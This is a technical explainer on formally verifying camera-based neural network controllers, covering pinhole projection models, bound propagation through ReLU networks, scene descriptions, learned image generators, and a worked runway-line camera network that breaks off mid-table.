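# Verifying vision-based controllers with camera projection and rendering models

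## The closed loop, the camera and what has to be proved

A vision-based controller is a program, now usually a neural network, that steers a machine using camera images, for example to land an aircraft, keep a car in its lane or hold a drone on course. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that the machine behaves correctly in every situation its model allows. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that simulators and field tests can handle full-size systems but give no guarantee about untested situations. A proof does give that guarantee, but it requires a mathematical model of everything involved, including the camera and whatever is in front of it.

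The methods treated here meet that condition directly. They specify the objects in the scene and the equations by which a camera turns those objects into pixels, and they analyse this description together with the network. The survey also covers methods that avoid the condition by replacing the camera and the perception network with error statistics from a dataset or with a contract that limits how far the estimated position may stray from the true one, or by training a generative network to produce the images. These alternatives adapt more easily to messy scenes, but their information about the camera comes from samples, whereas an explicit geometric model depends on its geometry being correct.

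### A loop with a camera in it

Time advances in steps, and one equation describes a step:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), N( C( x(t) ) ) )

Here x(t) is the state at step t. For a landing aircraft, it holds the position, altitude and pitch angle. The image map C takes the state to the camera image, the network N takes the image to a control action, and the dynamics f take the old state and the action to the new state. This repeating cycle is the closed loop. C depends only on the camera's pose, which is its position and orientation, so a still image does not reveal speed. In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Santa Cruz and Shoukry use an aircraft that flies at 25 metres per second and takes an image every tenth of a second, so it travels 2.5 m between images. A slightly wrong action at one step changes the next image, which changes the next action. Checking the network alone therefore does not show whether the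 aircraft lands.

The equation omits disturbances to the dynamics and anything besides the state that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes both, the second as an extra input to the camera. Writing C(x) with the state as its only argument assumes that two images from the same pose are always identical. Most of the geometric methods start from this large simplification.

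Two kinds of property matter, safety and liveness. A safety property holds if, from every starting state in a set X₀, the state never enters an unsafe set A. For an aircraft taxiing on the ground, A might contain every position more than d metres from the centre line. A liveness property holds if, from every starting state, the state eventually enters a goal set G. For example, Santa Cruz and Shoukry write "the aircraft eventually lands" as altitude and pitch angle both reaching zero. Taken literally, this is too strict for a model with steps of a tenth of a second, since the aircraft can be just above the ground at one step and below it at the next. A goal set that allows a small range of altitudes and pitch angles avoids the problem. Neither property is much use alone. For example, an aircraft that climbs away and never lands can satisfy many safety properties. Akinwande and colleagues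 therefore require both within a fixed number of steps T, which also allows a finite computation to check the liveness property.

### Why robustness to pixel changes does not answer the question

Most tools for verifying neural networks were designed to prove that a network's output stays within limits when each pixel of an image changes by at most some small amount ε. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains that this approach fails for a moving camera because a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and separate bounds on each pixel then have to be so loose that they are meaningless.

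If a camera's focal length is 500 pixels, a turn of one degree moves whatever was at the centre of the image by 500 × tan 1°, or about 8.7 pixels. A white line three pixels wide on dark asphalt then lands on entirely different pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the pixels the line has left drop from 1 to 0 and the pixels it now covers rise from 0 to 1, so ε would have to be 1 to cover the turn. But every possible image, including static noise, is within ε = 1 of every other, and a controller whose action barely varies over that set ignores its camera. A proof for ε = 0.01 can be correct without covering the one-degree turn.

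Far fewer images can actually occur. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for angles, while a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000. If only the camera's heading varies, the possible images lie along a one-parameter path through the space of all images. Ideally, verification would cover only the images that can occur, but nobody has a formula for that set. A real camera supplies the image for one pose at a time, and any number of photographs still leaves gaps between them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) states that verification needs a map from states to images that can be applied to whole sets of states, and that the physical camera does not provide one. A scene model (a mathematical description of the visible objects, with their shapes and colours) and a camera model together define such a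 map.

### From a point in the world to a pixel

Nearly all of this work uses the pinhole camera model, in which every ray of light passes through a single point on its way to the image. Its derivation takes four steps, and each one makes a proof harder.

**World to camera.** Let P be a point of the scene in world coordinates, T the position of the camera and R the rotation matrix that aligns the world's axes with the camera's. In the camera's own coordinates the point is

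(X, Y, Z) = R (P − T)

where Z is its depth, the distance along the direction in which the camera looks. Some authors write RP + T instead, in which case T is the position of the world's origin as seen from the camera. The entries of R are products of sines and cosines of the three angles, so this step is curved in the angles though linear in the position.

**Camera to image plane.** The image plane lies at the focal length F from the pinhole. The triangle from the pinhole to the image point has the same shape as the triangle from the pinhole to the scene point, so x/F = X/Z, and therefore

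x = F X/Z,  y = F Y/Z.

Dividing by depth makes distant objects appear small. Hata and Savarese point out in *CS231A Course Notes 1* that this step is not linear, because it divides by one of its inputs. Textbooks usually restore a matrix form by carrying depth as an extra coordinate and dividing at the end. This simplifies the algebra, but a verifier still has to handle the division.

**Metres to pixels.** A sensor w metres wide with N_x columns of pixels has N_x/w pixels per metre. Multiplying gives a focal length in pixels, a = F N_x/w, and shifting the origin from the image centre to a corner gives the position

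n = a X/Z + c_x,  m = b Y/Z + c_y

where (c_x, c_y) is the image centre and b equals a if the pixels are square. (The signs of a and b depend on which corner one counts from.)

**Rounding.** A pixel has whole-number coordinates, so the point falls in column ⌊n⌋ and row ⌊m⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a shape, one has to decide which pixels its projection covers. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) separates this "digital" step from the "analog" geometry before it. This is sensible because the geometry varies smoothly with the pose as long as the depth stays positive, while the rounded coordinates jump from one whole number to the next.

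Suppose a camera with a = 500 pixels views a runway threshold, the line where the usable surface begins, head-on from 1,000 m. If the threshold is 40 m wide, its width in the image is 500 × 40/1,000 = 20 pixels. Now suppose the distance Z is only known to lie between 990 and 1,010 m. The image width is 20,000/Z, which decreases as Z grows, so it lies between 20,000/1,010 ≈ 19.80 pixels and 20,000/990 ≈ 20.20 pixels, a range of about 0.4 pixels for a 20 m range of distances.

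Rounding to whole columns makes the image change in steps. If the image centre is at column 128, the ends of the threshold lie at 128 − 10,000/Z and 128 + 10,000/Z. They fall in columns 117 and 138 at every distance from 990 m to just under 1,000 m, in columns 118 and 138 at exactly 1,000 m, and in columns 118 and 137 from just over 1,000 m to 1,010 m. As far as the columns are concerned, this continuous range of distances produces only three different images, which makes them easier to enumerate. However, at 1,000 m, a millimetre of movement switches pixels completely on or off.

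The value of 500 for a may also be inaccurate. *Camera Modeling and Calibration*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, estimates the focal length of a phone camera by photographing a chessboard 20 cm wide from 31 cm away. The board covers 2,002 pixels, which gives a ≈ 3,103; the phone's specifications give 3,024, about 2.5% less. The chapter presents this as a rough check and recommends better procedures for serious use. An error of that size in the runway example would turn 20 pixels into about 20.5, a bigger shift than ten metres of distance causes. A proof that fixes a at a single value covers only one ideal camera. Ladner and colleagues also allow the camera parameters and the dimensions of the target to range over sets, but their results are looser. The pinhole equations also ignore the way lenses bend straight lines near the edges of the image and blur objects that are out of focus.

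### Bounding a small network

The image then goes into the network. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output neurons usually skip the ReLU. The network is piecewise linear, because it is a linear function once we fix which neurons are positive and which are zero. The number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Deciding exactly whether an output can cross a limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case, so practical tools compute bounds on the outputs instead.

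A network of three neurons is enough to show how. Let the single input d be the sideways distance, in pixels, from the image centre to the runway's centre line, and suppose the camera model has established that d lies between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron compute

h₁ = ReLU(d + 0.5),  h₂ = ReLU(d − 0.5),  s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

Trying a few values shows that the steering command s equals d when d is between −0.5 and 0.5, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two limits. The true range of s is therefore [−0.5, 0.5].

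Interval bound propagation pushes a lower and an upper bound through each operation in turn. Since d + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], h₁ lies in [0, 1.5]. Since d − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on s combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1, and the lower bound is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The result [−1, 1] is correct but twice as wide as the true range, because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately and ignores that both depend on d. An output of −1 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5 together, so d would have to be at most −0.5 and also equal to 1.

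Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. It encloses every operation between two linear functions of the input. If z ranges from −p to q, with p and q positive, then ReLU(z) lies below the straight line joining its two end values, q(z + p)/(p + q), and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Here this gives

h₁ ≤ 0.75(d + 1),  h₂ ≤ 0.25(d + 1),  h₁ ≥ α(d + 0.5),  h₂ ≥ β(d − 0.5).

For an upper bound on s, take the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂:

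s ≤ 0.75(d + 1) − β(d − 0.5) − 0.5.

With β = 0.75, the terms in d cancel, leaving s ≤ 0.625. The same reasoning with α = 0.25 gives s ≥ −0.625. With slopes of 0 or 1, the bounds are −1 and 1, no better than interval bounds, so current tools search for good slopes automatically.

Splitting the input range in two closes the remaining gap. For d between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always positive, so h₁ = d + 0.5 exactly, and the upper line for the second becomes h₂ ≤ 0.5d. Then s = d − h₂ ≥ 0.5d ≥ 0, and the lower line h₂ ≥ d − 0.5 gives s ≤ 0.5. The other half gives [−0.5, 0] in the same way, and the two halves together recover the true range. Splitting a problem into parts and bounding each part until all are settled is called branch and bound. This three-neuron example needs only one split, but a large network with many inputs can need an enormous number of parts.

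CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, builds its lines backwards from the output to the input. Linear bound propagation also works on operations outside neural networks. Estornell and colleagues note that existing software handles sines, cosines and other functions common in dynamical systems, so in principle one computation can run through the camera, the controller and the dynamics. Methods for verifying networks alone are mature, but the camera has had much less attention. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) surveys the network methods based on reachability, optimisation and search. A yearly competition compares the tools on standard hardware, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

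### Reachable sets, soundness and completeness

Back in the closed loop, the object of interest is the reachable set R(t), which contains all states the system can be in after t steps when it starts anywhere in X₀. It begins with R(0) = X₀ and continues with

R(t+1) = { f(x, N(C(x))) : x in R(t) }.

Computing R(t) exactly is usually infeasible, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state in R(t) and perhaps some that the system can never reach. This set is typically a box or another shape with flat sides. If it stays clear of the unsafe set A at every step up to T, so does R(t), and the safety property holds up to T. For landing, it suffices that the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal set G at a single step. This condition is stricter than the landing property, which lets different starting states land at different times.

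If the over-approximation touches A, the system may be dangerous or the bounds may just be loose. Suppose that in the steering example any command above 0.6 is unacceptable. The true maximum is 0.5, so the network is acceptable, but the interval bound of 1 and the linear bound of 0.625 are too loose to prove it. Only the cut into two halves gives a tight enough bound. The bounds get looser over many steps because each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous one. A search for counterexamples helps to distinguish a dangerous system from loose bounds. It simulates many individual starting states, and if even one reaches A, the modelled system is dangerous.

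A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the modelled system can behave unsafely. It is complete if it can also prove the safety of every safe system. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is much harder. Branch and bound can achieve it for questions about a ReLU network on its own, but the closed loop adds nonlinear dynamics, a camera and a long horizon, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe their algorithm as "sound but not complete". Soundness matters more for a safety case, because a false proof may lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a false alarm only takes time to investigate.

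The word "modelled" matters in that definition because the proof is about the model, which may differ from the real system. If a sound method is given the wrong focal length, its proof will be valid, but it will apply to a camera with that focal length and not to the real one. Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee carries over to the real system to the extent that the model of the sensor and the scene is faithful.

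Verification starts with choosing a description of the scene that is simple enough to analyse and rich enough to resemble what the camera will see. The verifier then computes an abstract image for a set of poses. An abstract image is a set of images, described by constraints on the pixels, that contains every image the model can produce from those poses. The verifier passes the abstract image through the network to obtain a set of possible actions, advances the set of states with the dynamics, and repeats this until the horizon T. Comparing the model with the real camera requires photographs and measurements, since no computation inside the model can reveal that the model is wrong.

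## Choosing a scene description that can be analysed

The amount of computation needed to find every image from a set of poses depends mostly on what the scene model contains. The same camera equations apply to a runway of two white lines and a street full of parked cars, but the runway is far easier to analyse.

### What makes an image map hard to analyse

The pinhole equations divide by depth, so bounds on a point's position in the image depend heavily on how close the camera can get to it. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point one metre to the side of the viewing axis appears 50 pixels from the image centre at a depth of 10 m, and 5,000 pixels away at 0.1 m. If the depth can reach zero within the set of poses, no finite bound exists. A verifier therefore needs a minimum distance between the camera and everything in its view.

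Rounding shifts a point by less than one pixel, but it also makes pixels switch on and off, for example at the ends of the runway threshold. Bounds on a pixel's brightness that cover both sides of a switch must include both its on and off values.

Occlusion causes jumps in colour that would remain even with infinitely fine pixels. For example, as a camera moves sideways past a post in front of a wall, the colour along a given line of sight changes abruptly from the wall's to the post's. To find that colour, the verifier has to determine which surface is nearest along the line of sight, and the nearest surface can differ between poses in the set.

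The scene description also affects how much work verification takes. An image of 96 by 96 pixels and a scene of 800 triangles make about 7.4 million pixel-triangle pairs. For one pose, a triangle either covers a pixel or does not, but for a set of poses it may cover the pixel from only some of them. These undecided cases take the most work. Forty undecided black-or-white pixels allow up to 2⁴⁰ images, about a trillion. Nearly all of these are geometrically impossible, but the verifier still has to exclude them.

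### Three ways to make it tractable

One way is to divide the poses into regions in which the map from pose to image is simple. In the most extreme version, the map is constant within each region. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that does this for triangle meshes by splitting space into image-invariant regions, within which the camera always records exactly the same image. The verifier then runs the network on one image per region. This loses no precision, but the only general upper bound on the number of regions is the number of different images that fit on the canvas.

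A change of coordinates can move the awkward part of the camera out of the network computation. Take an aircraft that flies straight towards a runway threshold of half-width w, at distance Z and with sideways offset s from the centre line. The ends of the threshold appear in columns c_x + a(±w − s)/Z, which is not linear in s and Z. Now describe the aircraft by p = s/Z and q = 1/Z instead. The columns become

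c_x ± a w q − a p,

which is linear in p and q. The division has not disappeared. If the aircraft moves forward by δ and sideways by μ in one step, the new coordinates are

q′ = q/(1 − δq),  p′ = (p + μq)/(1 − δq),

so the division is now in the dynamics. That is a better place for it, because the dynamics involve two variables and the network may involve thousands of neurons. The set of starting states also survives the change well. A box with |s| ≤ 10 m and Z between 900 and 1,100 m becomes the trapezoid |p| ≤ 10q with q between 1/1,100 and 1/900, which still has straight sides. Rotation makes matters worse, since it brings in sines and cosines, and the trick needs a scene simple enough that a few projected points determine the whole image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use a change of coordinates of this type for landing, and write what remains of the camera as a ReLU network.

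The most general way is to enclose each operation between bounds, exactly as linear bound propagation does for a neuron. Suppose a camera with a = 500 pixels views a sign 2 m wide from a distance Z between 10 and 20 m. The sign's width in the image is 1,000/Z pixels, and over this range

141.4 − 5Z ≤ 1,000/Z ≤ 150 − 5Z.

The upper line joins the two end values, and the lower line is the parallel tangent. The gap between them is 8.6 pixels. Cutting the range at 15 m and drawing new lines for each half reduces the gap to 3.4 pixels in the near half and 1.2 in the far half. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies bounds of this family to Gaussian splat scenes, which can be built from photographs of a real place. Matrix inversion and sorting the Gaussians by depth do not fit the standard method and need separate treatment. This approach works with almost any scene model, but the bounds loosen as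 operations accumulate, and tightening them means splitting the poses again. In practice the three approaches overlap considerably.

### A robot with a laser scanner

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) works out the division of poses for a complete closed loop. The robot moves on a flat floor with polygonal obstacles, and its heading never changes. It carries a LiDAR scanner, which sends out N laser beams at equally spaced angles and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The robot's dynamics are linear, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), and a ReLU network computes the action u from the scan. The aim is to find starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle or the outer wall.

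The scan turns out to be remarkably simple. Let e be the direction of one beam, P the robot's position and n · z = c the line that contains the obstacle edge the beam hits. The point of impact is P + re, where r is the distance travelled. Substituting it into the equation of the line gives

r = (c − n · P)/(n · e).

The beam direction is constant, so the denominator is constant and r is affine in P (a linear function plus a constant). The network receives each reading as the pair (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ is the beam's angle, and this pair is also affine in P. If the robot could turn, e would depend on the state and the formula would divide by a changing quantity, so the heading must be fixed. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant. A camera would not give an affine map even at a fixed heading, because it records the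 ratio X/Z rather than a distance.

The formula holds only while the beam hits the same edge. Suppose a wall stands at x = 10 m, and a box in front of it has its near face at x = 6 m, between y = 2 m and y = 4 m. If a robot at (x, y), to the left of the box, points a beam in the +x direction, the measured distance is 6 − x when y is between 2 and 4, and 10 − x otherwise. As the robot crosses y = 2, the beam grazes a corner of the box and the reading jumps by 4 m, again because of occlusion.

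Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor along the robot positions from which a beam hits a corner. To find these positions, they draw a line from each corner, for each beam angle, in the direction opposite to the beam until it meets an obstacle. A standard sweep algorithm finds where the lines cross, and a graph search collects the regions between them. They prove that each beam hits the same edge from every position in a region, so the whole scan is one affine function of position there.

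With 8 corners and 8 beams, the procedure produced 111 regions in 0.015 seconds. With 12 corners and 298 beams, more than the 270 readings the paper gives for real scanners, it produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. The measured growth looks closer to quadratic, although the paper calls it exponential. With 12 corners, going from 38 to 298 beams multiplies the number of beams by 7.8 and the number of regions by 59, which is close to 7.8². This is expected, because n straight segments can cut a plane into at most roughly n² pieces.

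The regions then become the states of a finite model. If the robot's state includes other variables, such as velocity, a grid divides those. The algorithm starts with a model in which the robot can move from any cell to any other in one step, then removes the moves it can prove impossible. Each check determines whether some state x in one cell and some state x′ in the other satisfy x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the network's output for the affine scan at x. All the constraints in this check are linear except those from the network's ReLUs.

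Sun and colleagues handle the ReLUs with satisfiability modulo convex programming, which splits the work between two solvers. A Boolean solver proposes which neurons are positive and which are zero, ignoring the weights, the dynamics and the scan. A convex solver then checks whether the linear constraints that remain under that choice have a solution. If they do not, it returns a small subset of conflicting constraints, and the Boolean solver avoids every combination that contains this conflict. To save checks, the algorithm first tries large regions built from only a few beams, because if the robot cannot reach a large region, it cannot reach any of the small ones inside it.

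The last stage works backwards from the obstacles. It marks every cell that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell with a possible move into an unsafe cell until nothing changes. A robot that starts in any of the remaining cells is safe for any number of steps. The method is sound, but it may reject starting states that are safe. Its definition of safety covers only the robot's positions at the time steps, so a robot that jumps across a thin obstacle between two steps counts as safe.

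Analysing the network takes much longer than cutting up the floor. A network with 32 neurons has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of positive and zero neurons, but within one region only 11 of them could occur. Finding these took 2.8 seconds. Depth matters more than size, as the times for one region show:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Combinations that can occur | Time for one region |
|---|---|---|---|
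| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 2.4 hours |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 293 s |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 3.5 hours |

Storing the conflicts found for a region speeds up every later check that starts there. For a network with two hidden layers and 82 neurons, one check took 2.6 seconds with the stored conflicts and more than an hour without them.

Sun and colleagues time these stages separately and report no safe set for a complete robot. A rough calculation suggests why computing one would be hard. In tests on eight regions, preparing the 82-neuron network took 54 to 216 seconds per region, with an average of two minutes. At that rate, 111 regions would take nearly four hours on one processor, and 142,487 regions would take about 200 days, before any moves are checked. Smaller regions should go faster because fewer combinations can occur in them, and the work is easy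 to parallelise. Still, using the exact partition to simplify the scan means analysing the network many more times.

### What each scene description assumes

Representing what a camera sees requires a richer scene model than this floor plan. The table compares seven scene descriptions in their basic form. "Motion" refers to the movement of objects in the scene, not of the camera.

| Scene description | Geometry | Colour | Motion | Calibration | Camera rotation | Resulting image map |
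|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygonal workspace (LiDAR) | Flat floor, polygonal obstacles | None, distances only | None | Exact beam angles | None | Affine in each region, jumps between regions |
| Runway lines | Two straight lines on flat ground | One shade for lines, one for background | None | Fixed focal length and pixel size | Pitch | ReLU network after a change of coordinates |
| Coplanar polygons | Shapes in one plane, so none stands in front of another | One shade per shape | None | Fixed values or ranges | Any, if all corners stay in front of the camera | Quotients for the corners, then a test of which pixels lie inside |
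| Triangle mesh | Surfaces made of triangles | One colour per triangle | None | Fixed | None, only position varies | Constant in each image-invariant region |
| Flat moving layers | Pictures on flat sheets in a known order | Any fixed picture | Each sheet can move separately | Enough to convert camera motion into sheet motion | About the viewing axis, if sheets only shift, scale and turn | Moved and resampled pictures, stacked in order |
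| Gaussian splats | Soft blobs fitted to photographs | One colour per blob | None | Known for the photographs and for the camera in the loop | Any | Smooth functions, sorted by depth and blended |
| NeRF | Opacity at every 3D point, fitted to photographs | Colour at every 3D point | None | As for splats | Any | A network evaluated many times along each ray, then a weighted sum |

Some of these assumptions are there mainly to make the analysis possible. For example, if each shape has a single shade, a pixel's value depends only on which shape covers it. A fixed camera direction removes the sines and cosines. If such an assumption is false, one can often drop it and accept looser bounds or more regions, as Ladner and colleagues do when they let the camera parameters vary.

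All seven descriptions assume that the scene contains only what they list. Unlike with the other assumptions, more computing cannot compensate if this one is false. For example, a proof for an empty runway does not cover a runway with a truck on it. Even the flat layers, which can move, have to be listed from the start.

Fitting the scene description to photographs avoids drawing the scene by hand and captures shadows, stains and vegetation automatically, but it also introduces unintended errors into the model. Mitra and colleagues mention a controller that uses a NeRF to predict its next camera image. Its developers list bounds on the reconstruction error as future work.

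### The alternative of a learned image generator

A verifier can also work without an explicit scene. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) trains a network to produce camera images for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. This network is the generator in a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). It turns a state and some random numbers into an image, and it is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

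The state consisted of the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. The generator also received two random numbers to account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. It was trained on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in the X-Plane flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Katz and colleagues then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network that takes four numbers and returns a steering command. Tools for low-dimensional controllers can handle this combined network. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and comes close to the centre within a few seconds.

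They argue against geometric models because an exact mapping from state to image "often does not exist in complicated, real-world scenarios". Skid marks, for example, are impractical to describe with equations, but a generator can learn to draw them from examples. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, go further and call geometric camera models "not applicable to complex scenarios", citing the triangle-mesh method. That method was slow, and Mitra and colleagues report that it needed about an hour for road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. As a general claim about geometric models, however, the statement is now less accurate, since *Abstract Rendering* handles scenes reconstructed from photographs and reports running 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method for computing abstract images of meshes.

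The drawback of generators is that the proof covers only generated images. Cai and colleagues state that safety with a cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Katz and colleagues try to measure the gap. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce in the same state, and they report the distribution of these distances. This check is useful, but it covers only the images in the dataset, which here came from a simulator. Also, a small distance between two images does not mean that the controller responds to them in the same way. Proving safety for all images within that distance of a generated one would fix this second problem, but the distance would have to be small enough for the proof to succeed.

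The random inputs also have no physical meaning, so there is no principled way to choose their range. The proof omits images that occur if the range is too narrow, and may fail just because it includes images that never occur if the range is too wide. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes the random inputs, so that each state produces one image. It also trains the generator to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the real images. On four control tasks, bounds on how well the system satisfied its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. Trajectories also stayed closer to those with the real images, although on the braking task, the most realistic of the four, the average deviation only fell from 5.26% to 4.45% of the state range.

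This gives up much of what made generators attractive. A generator with one image per state misses the same variation in appearance as a geometric model with fixed lighting, and the paper lists cluttered backgrounds and large changes of light as likely difficulties. It is also less critical of geometric methods than Cai and colleagues are, saying that they work well in structured settings such as runways and lanes but struggle in unstructured ones. The "real camera" in these experiments is a driving simulator or a simple 2D game. In both, a program computes the image from the state, so an image map already exists as code. For a game that draws a cart and a pole, writing that map as a few polygons would probably be easier than training a network to imitate it.

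Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but tie it to a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Their generator takes these quantities and the state as inputs. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the physical quantities rescale and shift its brightness and colour. A proof then covers a describable set of conditions, much as a geometric proof covers a range of focal lengths. On colour images from a braking simulation, a model with 29,000 parameters scored 0.82 for structural similarity to unseen frames (1 is a perfect match), while an earlier GAN with 3.9 million parameters scored 0.49.

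Generators also take a lot of computation to verify. Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 hours of GPU time to analyse a system with grey images of 32 by 32 pixels and a state of two variables. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and reached a result for every cell, finding 6,536 safe. The method of Cai and colleagues, which also used images from a cGAN, had left 38% undecided. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

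Geometric models lack that guarantee too, but their errors are easier to locate. An engineer can measure the width of a runway or the focal length of a lens and compare it with the value used in the proof. A generator's weights do not correspond to measurable quantities, so the only test is to compare its images with real ones. Geometry is therefore the better choice for a marked runway in good visibility. A busy street has too many objects to list completely, but a generator at least provides a model of the scene that can be analysed.

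Mitra and colleagues describe a method that combines the two. It starts from an ideal model of what the sensor should record and adds noise learned from real data. A generative model represents blur and similar disturbances, while a separate classifier predicts which readings a fault such as a reflected laser beam will corrupt. The guarantee depends on the learned noise matching real conditions, and the researchers plan to add a statistical bound on the mismatch to the proof.

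## Writing the camera as a network for a runway of two lines

A runway with two straight edge lines on flat ground is simple enough that a ReLU network can model most of what the camera does. Santa Cruz and Shoukry build such a network in their framework NNLander-VeriF. They calculate its weights from the camera's parameters and the pixel positions rather than training it. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network that maps a description of the aircraft's state to a control action, so an ordinary network verifier can analyse the two together. To handle the dynamics, the framework divides the states into cells, calculates how much the control action may vary within each cell, and uses the verifier to check that the network's output stays within that limit.

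The state consists of the aircraft's sideways position, altitude, distance along the runway and pitch angle. The camera takes square black-or-white images in which a pixel is 1 if it shows part of a runway line and 0 otherwise.

### Replacing the state with projected end points

Santa Cruz and Shoukry change coordinates to move the division by depth out of the camera. They describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, before rounding to whole pixels.

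Take their runway, 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, and an image of 16 by 16 pixels with its centre at (8, 8). Suppose the aircraft flies along the centre line at distance Z from the threshold, with altitude H and pitch θ, and let a be the focal length in pixels. For the left-hand line, the near end appears at

ζ₁ = 8 − 20a/Z,  ζ₂ = 8 − aH/Z

and the far end at

ζ₃ = 8 − 20a/(3,000 cos θ + Z),  ζ₄ = 8 − a(3,000 sin θ + H)/(3,000 cos θ + Z).

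The network takes a fifth coordinate, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, as an input because the test for lit pixels uses this value and a ReLU network cannot multiply two of its inputs.

The dynamics still act on the aircraft's position and pitch, so each step in the new coordinates converts back to the old state, applies the dynamics and converts again. This requires the conversion to be reversible, which the paper states without proof. On the centre line, the old state can be recovered because ζ₁ gives Z, ζ₂ then gives H, ζ₃ gives cos θ, and ζ₄ gives the sign of θ. The conversion is also reversible with a sideways offset, unless the aircraft is directly above the line or its extension. In that case, both ends of the line appear in column 8 at every distance, and the two remaining coordinates cannot determine altitude, distance and pitch.

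The right-hand line needs its own coordinates. When the aircraft is on the centre line, these mirror the left-hand line's coordinates, becoming 16 − ζ₁ and 16 − ζ₃ with the same rows, so they add no information. Off the centre line, they depend nonlinearly on those of the left-hand line. A verifier that treats them as independent inputs must also cover images in which the two lines move separately.

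The pitch angle θ is also missing from ζ₁ and ζ₂, so the threshold stays in the same place in the image when the aircraft's nose moves up or down. With a = 16, pitching a real camera by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) would shift everything near the image centre by a little over 3 pixels. The error arises because the formulas use the RP + T form of the camera equation, while the dynamics treat T as the aircraft's position relative to the ground. The printed formulas therefore describe a level camera in front of a runway that tilts about its threshold, and a proof based on them applies to that scene. Using R(P − T) would fix this without affecting the rest of the method, since the new coordinates would still be projected end points.

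### Testing whether a line crosses a pixel

Each pixel is a square with corners A, B, C and D. The camera network lights a pixel if the runway line crosses at least one of its four edges. To test the edge from A to B against the line from P = (ζ₁, ζ₂) to Q = (ζ₃, ζ₄), Santa Cruz and Shoukry use a textbook algorithm that computes four numbers:

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x
O₂ = ζ₃(A_y − B_y) + ζ₄(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x
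O₃ = −ζ₁A_y + ζ₂A_x + ζ₃A_y − ζ₄A_x + ζ₅
O₄ = −ζ₁B_y + ζ₂B_x + ζ₃B_y − ζ₄B_x + ζ₅

The signs of O₁ and O₂ show on which side of the edge P and Q lie. The signs of O₃ and O₄ show on which side of the runway line A and B lie. The line crosses the edge if O₁ and O₂ have opposite signs and O₃ and O₄ do too. The corners of a pixel never move, so each of the four numbers is a weighted sum of the ζs plus a constant, which one layer of a network can compute.

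Suppose the line runs from P = (4, 12) to Q = (7, 5), so that ζ₅ = 4 × 5 − 12 × 7 = −64. Take the pixel with corners A = (5, 9), B = (6, 9), C = (6, 10) and D = (5, 10). For the edge AB,

O₁ = 12 + 45 − 54 = 3
O₂ = 5 + 45 − 54 = −4
O₃ = −36 + 60 + 63 − 25 − 64 = −2
O₄ = −36 + 72 + 63 − 30 − 64 = 5

Both pairs have opposite signs, so the line crosses AB.

A ReLU network has no sign function, but it can compute |u| + |v| − |u + v|. This is zero if u and v have the same sign, and twice the smaller of |u| and |v| if their signs are opposite. The absolute values come from |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). To require opposite signs in both pairs, the network takes the minimum of the two results, using min(u, v) = (u + v)/2 − |u − v|/2. A positive minimum means that the line crosses the edge. For the four edges this gives:

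| Edge | O₁, O₂ | O₃, O₄ | Sign tests | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3, −4 | −2, 5 | 6, 4 | 4 |
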